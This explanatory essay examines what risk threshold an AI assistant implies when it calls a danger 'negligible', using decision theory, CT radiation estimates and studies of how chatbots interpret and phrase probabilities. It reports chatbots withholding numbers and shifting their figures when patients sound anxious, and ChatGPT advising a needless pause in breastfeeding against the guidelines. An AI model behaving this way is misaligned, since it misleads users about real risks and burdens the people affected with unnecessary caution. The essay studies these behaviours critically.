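# Whose risk threshold is implied when an AI assistant calls a danger negligible

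## What the word "negligible" claims

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT whether a symptom can wait until Monday, whether a software flaw needs fixing tonight, or whether an investment is safe. The answers often contain a phrase such as "negligible", "minimal" or "nothing to worry about". An assistant that uses such a phrase is describing how likely the danger is and also judging that the chance is too small to act on. A speaker's implied threshold is the level of risk below which their words suggest a danger isn't worth acting on, whether or not they state that level. Much of the theory about such thresholds comes from doctors, food-safety officials and weather forecasters, who had to think about them long before chatbots existed.

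### A question about X-rays

A 36-year-old with a long undiagnosed illness asked whether they had received a lot of radiation from a few CT scans (cross-sections built from X-ray images taken at many angles), three nuclear stress tests of the heart and some ordinary X-rays. *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams* (Jankowski, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) includes the answer from ChatGPT-3.5, an early version of the assistant. ChatGPT wrote, "The risk associated with a single X-ray is minimal," and added that CT scans give a higher dose but are still considered safe, that repeated scans add up, and that the benefits of these tests often outweigh the risks.

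ChatGPT uses "minimal" to mean "negligible" here, and its reply makes four claims. The first is that a single X-ray is unlikely to cause harm. ChatGPT gave no figure for that probability. It listed radiation doses, about 0.1 millisieverts for a chest X-ray and around 10 for an abdominal CT, but not the chance that such doses would cause illness. The second claim concerns severity, or how bad the harm would be. ChatGPT mentioned "radiation-induced health effects" but not cancer. The third concerns the downside of taking precautions. The past scans cannot be undone, so the only precaution left is to postpone or refuse the next one, and the downside of that is a late or missed diagnosis. The fourth claim is that the risk is not worth acting on. A reader could accept the first three claims and still reject the fourth.

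Scientific advisers have rules about this. The European Food Safety Authority separates its assessors, who estimate risks, from the officials who decide what to do about them. Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018), in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, told assessors to avoid the words "negligible" and "concern" altogether. Without a definition, they argued, such a word makes a judgement about the probability of harm and a second judgement about whether that probability is acceptable, and only the first is the assessor's to make. How much certainty is enough can vary from case to case with the costs and benefits, so the officials must settle it. A person asking ChatGPT about X-rays stands roughly where those officials stand, though with no staff and perhaps a strong wish for somebody to just give the answer. (Whether advisers should give verdicts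 at all is an old dispute in philosophy.)

"Negligible" can also mean either that a harm hardly ever happens or that it hardly matters when it does. The Advisory Committee on the Microbiological Safety of Food (ACMSF), which advises Britain's Food Standards Agency, for years used a scale that ranked risks by frequency alone. Infections with the bacterium *Campylobacter* are far more common than botulism, so they could look like the more important problem on that scale, although botulism is much more dangerous. ACMSF's *Fixed-term group on multidimensional representation of risks* (2020) proposed rating frequency and severity separately. Both new scales have "negligible" as their lowest category and define it as too little to merit consideration, so calling a risk negligible on either scale includes a judgment that it can be ignored.

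### When a precaution is worth taking

The simplest rule for deciding whether to act needs three quantities. Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *L* the loss if it happens, and *c* the cost of a precaution that, by assumption, prevents the harm completely. Doing nothing costs *p* × *L* on average. The precaution costs *c* every time. So it pays to take the precaution when

*p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*L*.

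The threshold is the ratio *c*/*L*. *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies* (Carter, 1972) credits the rule to Thompson and Brier's 1955 work on protection against bad weather. In an example from Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!*, protecting costs a tenth of the loss, so a user should act whenever the forecast probability exceeds 10%.

Suppose a danger has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a precaution to avoid it costs $10. For a reader who stands to lose $2,000, the threshold is 10/2,000, or 1 in 200. The danger falls well below that, and the average loss is only $2, so the precaution isn't worth buying. For a reader who stands to lose $20,000, the threshold is 1 in 2,000 and the average loss is $20, so the precaution is worth buying. An assistant that tells both readers the risk is negligible is right only about the first, even though both accept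 the figure of 1 in 1,000.

The calculation can also be done in reverse. Anyone who advises someone that a 1-in-1,000 danger is negligible is treating the loss as less than 1,000 times as bad as taking the precaution. That is a substantive claim about somebody's life or money, and the speaker may never have considered it.

Carter noticed much the same thing in weather forecasts, which in 1972 mostly said whether bad weather would come, without giving probabilities. A forecaster who predicts whichever outcome is more likely in effect assumes a threshold of 0.5 for everybody, including builders pouring concrete and farmers drying hay. Carter calculated that a cautious aircraft operator using probability forecasts of cloud height at Seattle would have had expenses equal to 11.2% of the protectable losses. The figure would have been 13.2% for an operator who received only the predicted category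 and played safe by preparing for weather one category worse.

The rule assumes that a precaution works completely, but few do, and one that removes only half the risk has a threshold twice as high. The rule also needs *c* and *L* on a common scale, which is easy with dollars but hard when comparing a day off work with a cancer thirty years later. It minimises the average cost over many similar decisions, but many people face a decision only once or could not survive a run of losses. Carter observed that an operator with little capital would sensibly protect more often than the rule advises. The rule also offers only two options, when often a third is to find out more. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) gives doctors two thresholds instead of one. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat; above the upper one, the doctor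 should treat at once; and between them, a test is worth its risks.

Even *p* depends on who is asking. Smith-Bindman, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging*, estimated about 20 future cancers per 1,000 CT scans of girls under one year old, compared with 2 per 1,000 for girls aged 15 to 17. Likewise, fasting is a small risk for most healthy adults but a serious one for someone with an eating disorder. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected 15,555 real health conversations with ChatGPT from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They had another AI model grade the safety of the replies twice, once from the conversation alone and once with what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. About one in four of the conversations graded safe on their own were graded unsafe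 for that user when the history was included. No clinician did the grading, and these are estimates of risk rather than counts of people harmed, but they suggest that a reply reasonable for the average reader can be wrong for the person who asked.

### One reader and a million readers

A popular assistant gives many users similar answers to similar questions. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite a 2025 figure of more than 700 million weekly users for ChatGPT. If a million people face the 1-in-1,000 danger, read that it is negligible, and do nothing, about 1,000 of them will come to harm.

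That number does not by itself refute the reply. If all million readers resemble the one with $2,000 at stake, their losses total $2 million, while a million precautions at $10 each would have cost $10 million. Multiplying both sides of the rule by a million leaves the threshold unchanged, but two other things do change.

The first is that a million readers don't all have the same amount at stake. Suppose half have $2,000 at stake and half have $20,000. If the assistant calls the danger "negligible" and everyone skips the precaution, the expected losses are $11 million. If it urges everyone to take the precaution and they do, the precautions cost $10 million. Advice that fits each reader's own threshold would cost $6 million: $5 million in precautions for those with more to lose and $1 million in expected losses for the rest. A single verdict for all readers would cost at least $10 million,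 even if the probability behind it were accurate.

The other change is in who can act and what they must give up to do so. A patient can avoid the radiation of a CT scan only by giving up the scan, but a hospital can sometimes lower the dose for everyone. Smith-Bindman and colleagues estimated that the 93 million CT scans performed in the United States in 2023 would eventually cause about 103,000 cancers, or roughly 1.1 for every 1,000 scans. If scanning continues at that rate, CT could come to account for about 5% of new cancer diagnoses each year. The researchers also pointed out that many examinations scan the patient several times when a single pass would be just as accurate for diagnosis. For a hospital that can drop the extra passes, *c* and the threshold are both close to zero, so it should act on a risk that a patient who needs a diagnosis is right to accept.

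The estimate comes from a model that relies heavily on data from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, and the total ranged from about 80,000 to 127,000 in the researchers' own checks. Radiologists do not all describe the risk in the same way either. Jankowski and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answer to the 36-year-old with an institutional one, which stated that no harm from the small amounts of radiation in medical imaging has been scientifically proven. The European Society of Radiology viewpoint *Balancing patients' benefits and risks in computed tomography* puts the risk at 1 or 2 extra cases of leukaemia or lymphoma per 10,000 children scanned, within about 12 years. It describes this risk as very small for each child but treats the national total as a real burden.

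### When somebody else bears the harm

Often the person who takes the precaution is not the one who would suffer the loss, although the discussion so far has treated them as the same. Among the Nigerian users in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's sample, 11% of women's health conversations concerned a dependent, such as a child, compared with 1% of men's. In India the figure was 3% for both. When a parent asks whether a child's fever can wait until morning, the parent bears *c*, in lost sleep and a taxi fare, and the child bears *L*. A purely selfish reading of the rule would count the parent's own loss as zero and never recommend the taxi. A sensible answer depends on how much the child's loss should count, which is a moral question that arithmetic cannot settle.

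People may also weigh someone else's loss more heavily than their own. Pozzessere (2023), in *Optimizing Communication of Radiation Exposure in Medical Imaging, the Radiologist Challenge*, recalls a woman in her fourth month of pregnancy who had a headache and disturbed vision after a head injury but refused a head CT for the sake of her baby. Refusing was itself dangerous, since an untreated brain injury threatens both mother and child. If a doctor had told her that the radiation risk to the baby was negligible, the doctor would have been comparing it with the risk of missing a bleed, while the woman may have been comparing it with no risk to the baby at all.

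Assistants do not always reassure in these cases. Jankowski and colleagues' study asked whether a mother must stop breastfeeding after a CT scan with iodine contrast, a dye that makes tissues show up on the image. ChatGPT replied that stopping for a short period is usually recommended because of potential risks to the infant. The institutional answer cited American College of Radiology guidelines that consider the contrast safe for mother and baby, and it left the mother to decide whether to pause for 24 hours. ChatGPT's answer implied a lower risk threshold. Its caution would burden both the mother and the baby, who would go without her milk for a while.

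### Doubt about the answer and verdicts on the danger

"I'm not sure" and "it's negligible" are different kinds of hedge, though both can sound like softening. "I'm not sure" means the speaker doesn't know the probability *p* well. "It's negligible" describes the danger, and a speaker can say it with complete confidence. In *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016) drew a related distinction in everyday speech between statements of confidence ("I'm fairly confident") and statements of likelihood ("I'd say it is fairly likely").

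Doubt about *p* can be a reason to look further, as it is for a doctor whose patient falls between Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds. But an assistant that calls a danger "negligible" is telling the reader to stop looking. Benford and colleagues require assessors who cannot estimate a probability to report it as unknown, not "unlikely", because readers would take "unlikely" for an estimate. Some phrases make doubt and estimate hard to tell apart. When ChatGPT told the 36-year-old that the exposure from each X-ray is "generally considered safe", "generally" could mean that most experts agree or that most X-rays do no harm.

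Language models describe how likely an event is better than they describe how certain a prediction is. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models on simulated predictions, each consisting of 100 sampled probabilities. The models chose phrases from fixed lists to describe the event's likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and the prediction's certainty. The two can vary independently. For instance, two of the simulated predictions both peak at a 5% chance, but the standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points in the first and 3.5 in the second. A good description would call both events very unlikely and the first prediction much more certain. The models usually repeated the same phrase for the same input, but their phrases matched the numbers imperfectly, and considerably worse for certainty than for likelihood.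 Giving them the summary figures directly did not fix the problem. Most of the nine were small open models, and the largest commercial one was GPT-5.4, so newer assistants may do better.

### Whose threshold it could be

The implied threshold would most obviously be the user's, since the user's health or money is at stake. But an assistant can match that threshold only by guesswork or luck unless it asks about it, and ChatGPT never asked the 36-year-old how a small chance of a later cancer compared with more years of an unexplained illness.

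The threshold could also belong to a profession. Radiologists have conventions about which doses are acceptable, and "considered safe" presumably refers to the judgement of people like them, though ChatGPT did not name anyone. Or the threshold could belong to the developer. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, as minimising the risk of harm "through sensible defaults". That passage is about violence, but a usual level of reassurance about X-rays would also be a default, set for people who have not chosen their own.

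The threshold may also come from people who never set out to choose one. A language model learns how to use "minimal" from human writing, and developers then adjust the model using people's ratings of its replies. Jankowski and colleagues asked 328 patients in Switzerland, the United States and Lebanon to score ChatGPT's answers and the institutional ones on a seven-point scale without knowing which was which. Experts in an earlier study had found the two comparable, but the patients preferred ChatGPT's by 0.70 points for satisfaction and 0.51 for reassurance. On the 36-year-old's question, however, the two answers satisfied patients about equally, and the institutional one, which called the dose "extremely low", scored slightly higher for reassurance. A model trained on patients' ratings could therefore learn to reassure people differently from one trained on radiologists' ratings, even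 though the patients had rated only their impressions of the answers, not how much risk they would accept.

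## What assistants mean by "rare" and "unlikely"

Comparing a danger with a threshold requires some idea of how probable the danger is. Assistants often express this with a verbal probability, a word or phrase such as "rare", "unlikely" or "possible" used instead of a number. The reader then has to translate the word into a rough number, and drug regulators, patients and chatbots do this very differently.

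### Three scales for one word

European drug labels use five frequency words with fixed meanings for side effects. In its 2009 guideline on product information for health professionals, the European Commission defined "very common" as 1 patient in 10 or more, "common" as 1 in 100 up to 1 in 10, "uncommon" as 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100, "rare" as 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 1,000, and "very rare" as anything lower. Drug companies may not add general remarks such as "adverse reactions are normally rare". If their data sources give different frequencies, they should normally use the higher category.

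Patients interpret these words differently. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviews 33 studies published between 1967 and 2020. On average, lay people took "rare" to mean a 10% chance and "common" to mean 59%. Individual answers ranged from 0 to 80% for "rare" and from 10 to 100% for "common", so one person could take "rare" to mean a higher probability than another took "common" to mean. Two of the studies, with 1,053 participants in total, compared answers with the drug-label scale. On average, about 70% of people gave answers outside the intended range.

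In March 2025, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025, *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*) asked four chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about ten such words. They wrote 800 questions for each chatbot, worded as a patient might ask them, and varied the severity of the condition and whether the patient sounded anxious. In a second experiment, they instructed the chatbots to answer with a single probability. The table gives those answers for mild conditions and calm wording, next to the other two scales.

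| Word | Drug-label range | Lay average | Average of four chatbots | Lowest and highest chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10.0% | 4.2% | 1.6% and 6.0% |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 17.6% | 11.8% | 9.5% and 15.0% |
| Common | 1–10% | 58.7% | 36.2% | 16.5% and 65.5% |
| Very common | 10% or more | 60.1% | 64.8% | 41.8% and 80.0% |
| Unlikely | not defined | 17.7% | 19.2% | 18.0% and 20.5% |
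| Possible | not defined | 43.3% | 30.0% | 13.8% and 55.5% |
| Likely | not defined | 71.9% | 69.1% | 66.8% and 74.2% |

The chatbots and lay readers differ by less than two percentage points on "unlikely", which has no official meaning on drug labels. They differ much more on words like "rare" and "common", which regulators have given technical meanings.

Jackson and colleagues concluded that the chatbots were closer to lay readers than to the official scale. For "rare", that depends on whether closeness is measured by difference or by ratio. The chatbots' figure of 4.2% differs slightly less from the label's ceiling of 0.1% than from the lay average of 10%, but it is 42 times the ceiling and a bit less than half the lay average. The ratio is the better measure for decisions, because the average loss from a danger is proportional to its probability.

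The chatbots also differed from each other in ways the averages don't show. Gemini put "common" at 65.5%, while Claude put it at 16.5%, not far above the label's range. But Claude also put "uncommon" at 15.0%, so a patient who asked it about both words would have seen almost no difference between them.

Experts do not agree on which scale is right. According to Vanderbilt Health's account of the chatbot study, the US National Institutes of Health counts a disease as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 Americans at a time, or fewer than 1 person in 1,650. That fits the drug-label range. *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk* (Hashim, 2024) recommends that doctors use "rarely" for about 10 cases in 100, because standard meanings should follow how people already understand the words. A chatbot's figure of 4.2% for "rare" is far too high by the first standard and somewhat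 too low by the second.

### A side effect read on the wrong scale

If 10,000 people take a medicine whose label lists a side effect as rare, the label means that between 1 and 10 of them will get it. The chatbots' average interpretation is 420 people, and the lay interpretation is 1,000. If the label lists the side effect as common, it means between 100 and 1,000 people, while the chatbots' interpretation is 3,620 and the lay interpretation is 5,870.

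A patient who asked one of these chatbots what "rare" means could therefore get a figure 42 to 420 times too high. Whether that changes what the patient does depends on the patient's threshold. Going by the label's definition, someone who would give up the medicine only if the chance of the side effect exceeded 1% should keep taking it, but they would stop if they went by the chatbots' figure. The same is true for anyone with a threshold between 0.1% and 4.2%. Still, the chatbots' figure would be closer to the label's definition than many patients' own guesses. A patient with a threshold of 5% who assumed "rare" meant 10% might have stopped the medicine, and the chatbot's answer would correct that mistake.

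The error reverses if an assistant calls a 4% danger "rare" and the reader is a pharmacist who knows the label scale. The pharmacist would think the danger is at least 40 times less likely than the assistant meant. Jackson and colleagues tested how chatbots interpret words but not which words they choose, so their results only make this a possibility.

Some of the gap may come from how researchers ask. Most people asked what percentage "rare" means will not think of hundredths of a percent, so a percentage scale may push answers up. Andreadis and colleagues left Graham, Martin and Browne (2009) out of their averages for a related reason: its list of frequencies offered nothing larger than 1 in 100, which pushed answers down. The list went down to 1 in 10,000, and 58% of the 262 women with breast cancer in the study chose that figure for "rare", which is within the label's range.

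People also do better when they start from the number. Cheung, Wee and Thumboo (2010), in *Risk communication in clinical trials*, gave patients a frequency and asked which of the five label words described it. For 1 in 4,000, which is officially "rare", only 24% chose that word and 34% chose "uncommon". For 1 in 200, which is officially "uncommon", 29% chose that word and 45% chose "common". The most popular answers were one category too high, a much smaller error than reading "rare" as 10%. When a chatbot says only "rare", readers see neither a list of frequencies nor the neighbouring words, so they have to decide for themselves what frequency it means.

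### Numbers that disappear when the stakes rise

The chatbots' figures in the table exist because Jackson and colleagues demanded them. When the researchers asked as an ordinary patient would, the chatbots often discussed the word without giving any number. The researchers called this abstention, and this is how often it happened:

| Chatbot | All questions | Severe condition | Anxious wording |
|---|---|---|---|
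| ChatGPT-4o | 93.5% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 93.0% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Grok 2.0 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 91.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.9% | 38.5% | 42.8% |

Overall, a severe condition multiplied the odds of abstention by 3.25, and anxious wording multiplied them by 4.63. The odds are the chance of abstaining divided by the chance of giving a number, so abstention did not become 4.63 times as frequent. ChatGPT's could not have, because it already abstained almost every time. If half of the 800 questions were anxious, as the margins of error suggest, ChatGPT gave a number in about 11.5% of its answers to calm patients and 1.5% of its answers to anxious ones. For Claude the share fell from about 81% to 57%, and for Gemini it barely changed. Anxious wording also made the answers 69% longer and slightly easier to read.

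Readers who know the probability *p* of a harm can compare it with their own threshold, which is the burden of a precaution divided by the loss it prevents. Without *p*, they must either accept whatever threshold lies behind the assistant's wording or ignore the wording. The need for a number also grows with the severity of the harm. If a harm is 5,000 times as bad as the precaution, the threshold is 1 in 5,000, which falls inside the official drug-label range for "rare". Even a reader who knew that scale could not tell from the word alone whether the danger was above or below the threshold.

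Abstention was reasonable in some respects, because the patients were asking what a word meant, often no single number is correct, and the numbers that the chatbots gave under instruction were far from the official ones. A chatbot that withheld its 4.2% arguably spared the patient a misleading figure. But these reasons don't explain why abstention rose, since "rare" is no better defined for a calm patient with a mild condition than for a frightened patient with a serious one. For the words that the European Commission has defined, a chatbot could also have quoted the official range. This would have suited most patients, since the majority wanted numbers, either alone or with words, in 10 of the 12 groups whose preferences Andreadis and colleagues reviewed.

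In the second experiment, which did not let chatbots abstain, Jackson and colleagues also found that severity or anxious wording significantly changed the figure in 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and word. A patient's fear is not evidence of how often a side effect occurs, so a chatbot that only reported probabilities would have no reason to change its figure in response.

### What newer models do

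Intelligence agencies worried about these words long before chatbots existed. Sherman Kent of the CIA surveyed what numbers people had in mind when they used phrases such as "probable" and "little chance". *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared 17 such phrases in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from 123 people. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 phrases and GPT-4 on 12. *When "Probably" Isn't Enough* (Ballon, 2026), an article for the University of Southern California about the later journal version, gives the total as 13 of 17. It adds that people took "likely" to mean about two-thirds, whereas GPT-4 often put it near four-fifths. Both models are now several generations old, and newer ones match human usage more closely.

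Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model ten times to convert each of 11 expressions into a probability, given as a whole number from 0 to 100. They compared the answers with human values from Mosteller and Youtz's 1990 synthesis of 20 studies. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They differed most on "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%.

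Between those fixed points, the models usually gave higher numbers than people did. For example, people's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, and the models' to about 96, so the models were higher by roughly five points per word. Petridis and colleagues also suspected that the models' upward shift was larger for negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable", but the evidence for that is weak. The extra shift averaged 2.1 points, on the border of statistical significance, and it was no longer significant when the models had to explain their answers.

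The researchers worry that the shift could falsely reassure readers. If a model uses "unlikely" for a 25% chance and its reader takes the word to mean 20%, the reader will underestimate every danger that the model calls unlikely. This argument assumes that a model uses the same scale to choose words as it does to interpret them, and a further test supports the assumption for the larger models. The researchers gave each model a number, asked for a phrase to describe it, and then separately asked what number the phrase stood for. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original number by 4.5 points on average. Llama3-8B, a small open model, was off by 27.7 points. Always answering 50 would have produced a smaller average error, 25 points.

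These results do not fully agree with the chatbot study. Jackson and colleagues found that chatbots put "possible" below the lay average rather than above it. They found the same for "rare", which was not among the 11 expressions in the newer test. The difference could come from the medical setting, the models or the human estimates used for comparison. The newer test relied on old human estimates. Kucharski's *CAPphrase* (2026) provides more recent ones for 19 phrases, from more than 5,000 people who took an online quiz. The newer test also does not measure abstention, because Petridis and colleagues told the models to reply with a number.

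The nine-model test by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues had models turn numbers into phrases, which is closer to what an assistant does when it writes a reply. The researchers scored how reliably models gave stronger phrases to higher probabilities, and deducted points from models that left some of the seven phrases unused. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood and chose the same phrase every time for the same probability. The next best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78, and most of the rest did considerably worse. Compared with ranges set by experts, GPT-5.4's phrases were off by 8 percentage points on average, and those of seven other models by 24 to 41.

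All nine models tended to choose phrases that overstate the probability, although GPT-5.4 did so by only about one point. This is the opposite of the false reassurance that Petridis and colleagues predicted. The two studies used different measures and mostly different models, so neither refutes the other, but the direct test of word choice does not support the idea that models systematically understate dangers.

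The subject also affected the choice of phrase. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues presented the same probabilities as forecasts about floods, cancer, severe allergic reactions to a drug, gambling, restaurants and the northern lights. Most models' accuracy varied with the subject, but not in any consistent direction, and the models as a group were neither more nor less accurate when the stakes were high. GPT-5.4 was largely unaffected by the subject, which is desirable if a phrase is only meant to report a probability.

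### From the probability to the verdict

Even if an assistant always uses the same phrase for the same probability, the phrase doesn't settle whether the risk is acceptable. A 5% chance that a restaurant disappoints and a 5% chance that a painkiller causes anaphylactic shock may both be "very unlikely", but most people would accept the first and ask for a different drug to avoid the second. A test that compares the phrase only with the probability would count both uses as correct, whatever the assistant advises next. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues noted that appropriate actions and trade-offs were outside the scope of their study.

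An AI assistant can add a judgment about a risk without changing the facts. In an imagined example from Ballon, a doctor notes that serious side effects of a vaccine are unlikely, by which she means 1 or 2%. An AI assistant turns her note into an email to the patient that calls the side effects infrequent but warns of "a meaningful risk". "Infrequent" is a fair paraphrase of "unlikely", but "meaningful" adds that the risk is large enough to matter, which the doctor had not said. A test of what "infrequent" means would not detect this addition.

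The tests also provide little information about the very small probabilities that people tend to call "negligible". The lowest probability that Cerda-Mardini and colleagues simulated was centred on 5%, or 50 times the ceiling for a "rare" side effect. Petridis and colleagues used a whole-number percentage scale, which has nothing between 0 and 1%, so no model could have given the official meaning of "rare". An average error of 4.5 percentage points is small for a word like "likely", but it is 45 times as large as a probability of 1 in 1,000.

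None of the three studies of newer and older chatbots, by Jackson, Petridis and Cerda-Mardini and their colleagues, includes "negligible" in its word list. The word is also missing from the 115 phrases in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which compiles human readings from earlier research to study how models express doubt about their own answers. The closest phrase is "non-negligible chance", which 27 people put at about 60%. Literally, it covers any chance worth considering, which for a fatal harm might be well under 1%, but the raters seem to have heard it as "more likely than not". "Small chance" came out at 29%. Twenty-seven people is a small sample, and their answers don't show how they would have read "negligible", but an assistant that warns of a "non-negligible" 2% risk could alarm its reader far more than intended.

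Hashim discusses "negligible risk", citing a 2020 survey by Wiles, Duffy and Neill of patients preparing for surgery. The patients' interpretations didn't match the phrase's meaning, and with phrases like "low risk" people tended to confuse how often a complication occurs with how bad it is. Hashim advises doctors to avoid both "negligible" and "low risk". Severity may also affect how people interpret plainer words. In the review by Andreadis and colleagues, people estimated the chance of a "rare" severe event at 10.1% and a "rare" mild one at 14.1%, although the margins of error overlap.

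For European drug labels, the European Commission tells companies to grade a medicine's influence on driving as "no or negligible", minor, moderate or major, and requires special warnings or precautions only for moderate and major influence. A medicine graded "no or negligible" therefore needs no such warning, whatever the exact probability of an accident. To find an assistant's implied threshold in the same way, researchers would have to keep the probability of harm fixed, vary the severity of the harm and the burden of the precaution, and record when the assistant stops advising people to act.

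## How people read an assistant's hedges and reassurances

Even well-chosen words help only if readers respond to them sensibly. Most experiments with AI assistants have tested hedges that express doubt about an answer, such as "I'm not sure, but...". Experiments on words for the size of a danger, such as "unlikely", have mostly used doctors or climate scientists as the speakers. Little of this research covers how people respond when an assistant calls a danger "negligible".

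### What people did after asking a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK, wrote ten medical scenarios, and asked participants to identify the underlying condition and choose a course of action. They randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source it liked.

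Working alone, the models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases but chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The models were far better at recognising a condition than at judging what to do about it. Judging what to do also depends on how much risk is acceptable, so some of the models' "wrong" actions may reflect a different risk threshold from the one behind the reference answers rather than a gap in medical knowledge.

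Much of the models' medical knowledge never reached the people using them. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes produced misleading or incorrect information, according to the press release carried by Nature Asia (2026). A chatbot given only half of someone's symptoms may call the danger small and be right about those symptoms. Neither the standard tests of medical knowledge nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures.

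Newer models may ask better questions than those three did. The trial compared people's choices after whole conversations, so it can't show which phrases people relied on. Other researchers have changed a few words at a time.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

In September 2023, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024, *I'm Not Sure, But...*) asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Some participants had no AI help. The rest saw answers that the researchers had collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, an early AI search engine, and attributed to a fictional system. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Some of this group saw only plain answers. For the others, half the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random,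 so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one.

People who saw only plain answers agreed with the system 80.9% of the time. First-person hedges lowered that to 74.8% and raised the share of correct final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, but these could have been due to chance. People without AI help got 74.2% right, mostly by searching the internet. The table separates the questions the system answered correctly from those it got wrong.

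| What people saw | Correct when the system was right | Correct when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Plain answers only | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, plain answer | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answer | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, plain answer | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answer | 83.1% | 48.0% |

A first-person hedge gained 8.4 percentage points on wrong answers and lost 3.0 on right ones. If those effects stayed the same for a better system, placing first-person hedges at random would help overall only if the system was right less than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 57%. An assistant that is right 90% of the time would therefore make its users slightly worse off by hedging at random. These thresholds are rough because they are based on an exploratory analysis of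 only four questions of each kind.

The first-person group also did better than the plain-answers group on wrong answers without a hedge (43.6% against 33.0%). Perhaps seeing a few hedges made people warier of everything else the system told them.

Of the 186 participants who saw hedges, 102 thought the system had hedged because it couldn't answer the question properly, for instance after finding conflicting information. A few suspected that it was avoiding liability, trying to seem more human or following a rule against giving medical advice. A hedge gives people little reason to check the answer if they think its purpose is to avoid liability.

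First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. People who saw them rated their willingness at 2.91 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for those who saw plain answers and 3.36 for those who saw impersonal hedges. This gives developers a commercial reason to avoid first-person hedges, even though they did the most to protect people from wrong answers.

### Putting the doubt in the right place

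Hedges would be more useful if they appeared mainly on answers that are less likely to be correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people in the United States read answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o gave to exam and trivia questions, along with the models' explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

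People who read the models' ordinary explanations tended to overestimate the models' accuracy and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they had more confidence in the right answer only about 59 or 60% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. The probabilities the models assigned internally were higher for the right answer about 75 to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that was missing from the explanations.

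In a second experiment, the researchers instructed the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their internal probability. People were more confident in the answers when the wording expressed more certainty. They judged the models' reliability considerably more accurately in the cases where the wording happened to match the internal probability.

But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants didn't know enough to replace an answer they doubted. They kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, their new answers were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's original answers to the same questions.

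Longer explanations also made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The chatbots in Jackson and colleagues' study gave anxious patients longer answers with fewer numbers. If the effect of length carries over from trivia to health, those patients could become more confident in answers that give them fewer numbers to base a decision on.

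### When a display of doubt replaces checking

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested other ways of showing uncertainty, using the same type of medical question as Kim and colleagues. They divided 192 US graduates who did not work in medicine into four equal groups. Everyone saw the same eight answers from GPT-4o mini, four of which were wrong. The first group saw no information about uncertainty. The second saw a single score for each whole answer, the third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and the fourth saw red shading on the words the model was least certain of.

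None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. The group with no display got 65.7% right, and the others got between 61.7% and 64.8%. The shaded words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. The diagram didn't change agreement, but people who saw it checked less. They clicked on links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group with no display, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%.

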